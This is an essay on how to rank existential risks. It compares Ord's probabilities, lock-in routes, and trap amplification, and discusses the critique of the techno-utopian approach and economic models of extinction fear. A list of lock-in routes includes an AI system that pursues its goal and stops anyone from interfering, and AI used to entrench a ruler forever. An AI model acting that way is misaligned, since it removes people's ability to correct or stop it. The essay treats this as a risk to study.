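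The benefits of preventing extinction can fade too. If every century carried the one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe that Ord gives for this one, humanity would have only a 16% chance of avoiding one over the next ten. The case for maxipok therefore depends on later centuries being much safer than this one. A lasting fall in risk would itself be a persistent change, so anyone who doubts that changes persist has less reason to expect a very long future.

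### Three lists

The table compares Ord's estimates with the lists that follow from lock-in and from the Anthropocene traps.

| Criterion | At or near the top | Missing from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of existential catastrophe this century (Ord) | AI (1 in 10), engineered disease (1 in 30) | Overconsumption, short-termism |
| Effect on what becomes locked in (MacAskill and Assadi) | Goals of the first human-level AI systems, world government, rights of digital minds, division of space | Natural disasters |
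| Number of other traps amplified (Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues) | Division, short-termism, overconsumption, technological autonomy | Nuclear weapons, pandemics |

AI is the only danger near the top of all three lists, but for different reasons. It might kill everyone, it might preserve one set of values forever, and the raters thought poorly controlled automation would worsen eight other traps. Ord, MacAskill and Assadi draw on many of the same arguments about AI, so the agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it appears.

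Overconsumption ties for first in Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues' count of how many other traps each trap amplifies, but it has no convincing route to extinction. Engineered disease is nearly the opposite, since it could kill a great many people without any other trap getting worse first. It would lock in very little unless it killed everyone or changed who held power. The count is most useful for finding measures that help with several problems at once, though it ignores how strong each effect is.

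Even the first list does not rank risks by probability of extinction. MacAskill points out that a 20% existential risk does not imply an 80% chance of survival, because people could live through some existential catastrophes. According to Cremer and Kemp, journalists repeatedly report Ord's one in six estimate of existential risk as the risk of extinction.

Researchers on lock-in have also proposed ways to rank the routes to it. One scheme gives priority to routes that are severe, likely and near in time. It counts a lock-in as severe if it is harmful, oppressive, persistent and widespread. Nearness matters because people may be unable to do anything once the lock-in is complete. The resulting list contains four broad routes:

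- an AI system pursues its goal and stops anyone from interfering;
- a malevolent ruler uses AI to stay in power forever;
- a powerful group settles some feature of the world, by vote, by war or by outcompeting everyone else;
- an ideology that rejects reason stops moral and intellectual progress.

Extinction fits this scheme badly because it leaves no one alive to oppress. The scheme also gives no weights, so it can't be used to rank a likely but mild lock-in against a severe but unlikely one.

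MacAskill and Assadi suggest a broader threshold that would include any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Ord estimates that climate change has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, so it would just qualify if people could remove all of that risk. All natural causes of extinction together pose a risk of less than about 0.011% per century, well below the threshold.

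Cremer and Kemp would judge a process by how much it raises the overall chance of extinction, rather than by whether it could kill everyone alone. They think the second test rewards speculation, because researchers can more easily tell a complete story about a machine nobody has built than about a climate they can measure. Suppose the overall chance of extinction is 5%, and a hotter climate raises it by a tenth, to 5.5%, by weakening governments. That adds half a percentage point, five times as much as a separate hazard with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Their question is better, but the tenth in this example is invented, and researchers can't yet replace it with a measurement.

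### Before and after the point of no return

Irreversibility makes a danger more urgent as its point of no return approaches. After that point, irreversibility becomes a reason to spend money on something other than prevention. If the Greenland ice sheet passed its point of no return, this would mean moving cities or building sea walls, although cutting emissions could still slow the melting and limit other damage.

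People usually have to decide without knowing whether they are too late. Suppose prevention has a benefit of 100 if there is still time and none otherwise, while spending the same money on adaptation has a benefit of 20 either way. Prevention is the better choice unless the chance that it is too late exceeds 80%. The fact that a disaster is probably unavoidable is therefore often a weak reason to stop trying to prevent it.

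People may also need to deal with a less important danger first. For example, one danger might have a 2% chance of ending humanity and be preventable only in the next ten years, while another has a 5% chance and is preventable at any time in the next century. A team that needs ten years for each should start with the smaller danger so that it can prevent both. If the team has money for only one, it should choose the larger.

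People can adapt to the loss of an ice sheet, but not to extinction. If humanity's extinction really had become unavoidable, people could only delay it or make it less painful. Someone who wrongly believed this might give up measures that would have worked. Someone who wrongly believed extinction was still avoidable would waste money on measures that could not prevent it, which is usually much less harmful.

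### Whose loss counts

Ranking dangers by how much of humanity's potential they would destroy requires deciding what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp argue that the best-known definitions of existential risk reflect what they call the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being), and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future have overriding importance).

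Few people hold all these views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Yet researchers who hold such views advise governments on risks that everyone faces.

Their most telling example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both this and extinction in a nuclear war next year as existential catastrophes. Bostrom could reply that two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. But someone who follows maxipok strictly cannot use that reply, because maxipok distinguishes outcomes only by whether an existential catastrophe happens, not by which kind.

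Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined and proposes that people first make the world safe and then reflect at length on what they want. Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot know which threats to remove until they know what they are protecting. They concede that some cases need little reflection, since almost nobody would choose a nuclear winter and most people would agree to avoid extinction. They therefore want researchers to study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what makes a future good. They also want the public to deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

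A person can reject all three parts of the techno-utopian approach and still give extinction a very high priority. Suppose she wants a population of 8 billion ordinary people to continue on Earth for 100,000 years, and values each future life at 1% of a present one. If each person lives 80 years, about 10 trillion people would live in that time. At 1% each, they would together count for more than 12 times as much as everyone alive today.

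Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct and that no risk analysis is free of values. Public deliberation is also limited because the people with the most to lose from extinction or a permanent dictatorship have not been born and cannot take part.

Their objection applies more strongly to lock-in than to extinction. To prevent extinction, people need to agree only that humanity should continue, but to choose between two lasting world orders, they have to decide which is better. MacAskill and Assadi's proposal makes that decision central. One partial solution is to support arrangements that later generations can revise, which doesn't require deciding which order is best.

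### Does fear of extinction make people less careful?

A ranking has little effect if people will not pay to reduce the risks at the top of it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging extinction risk could make them less willing to pay. In their economic model, people value future consumption less because they may not be there to enjoy it. Let *m* be a person's yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes and *M* the yearly risk of human extinction. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by

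(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*).

If her family stays the same size, someone who cares equally about all her descendants multiplies it by only 1 − *M*, because her children can use her savings if she dies, but nobody can if humanity dies out.

Suppose this family can pay 1 now for a benefit of 1.5 in 50 years. If it believes *M* is 0.1%, the benefit is worth 1.43 today, so the family invests. If it comes to believe *M* is 1%, the benefit is worth only 0.91, and the family would rather spend the money now. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater fear of extinction would make societies invest less in the distant future, including in preventing extinction.

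They allow one exception, for a measure that people believe will lower the risk. This covers most prevention, because hardly anyone pays for a safeguard they expect to fail. If each year of humanity's existence is worth 1, the whole future is worth 1/*M* in their model, where *M* is the annual risk of extinction. Halving *M* permanently doubles this value, a gain of 1,000 when *M* is 0.1% and of 100 when it is 1%. Removing the risk for a single year gains 1 in both cases. People who think the risk is zero see nothing to gain from either measure, so acknowledging the risk gives them a reason to act.

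The paradox is more convincing for projects such as a railway or a forest, which would pay off only if humanity survived for other reasons. Even there the effect may be small, because people in experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite discount the future by about 33% a year on average. A rise in *M* from 0.1% to 1% would add little to that.
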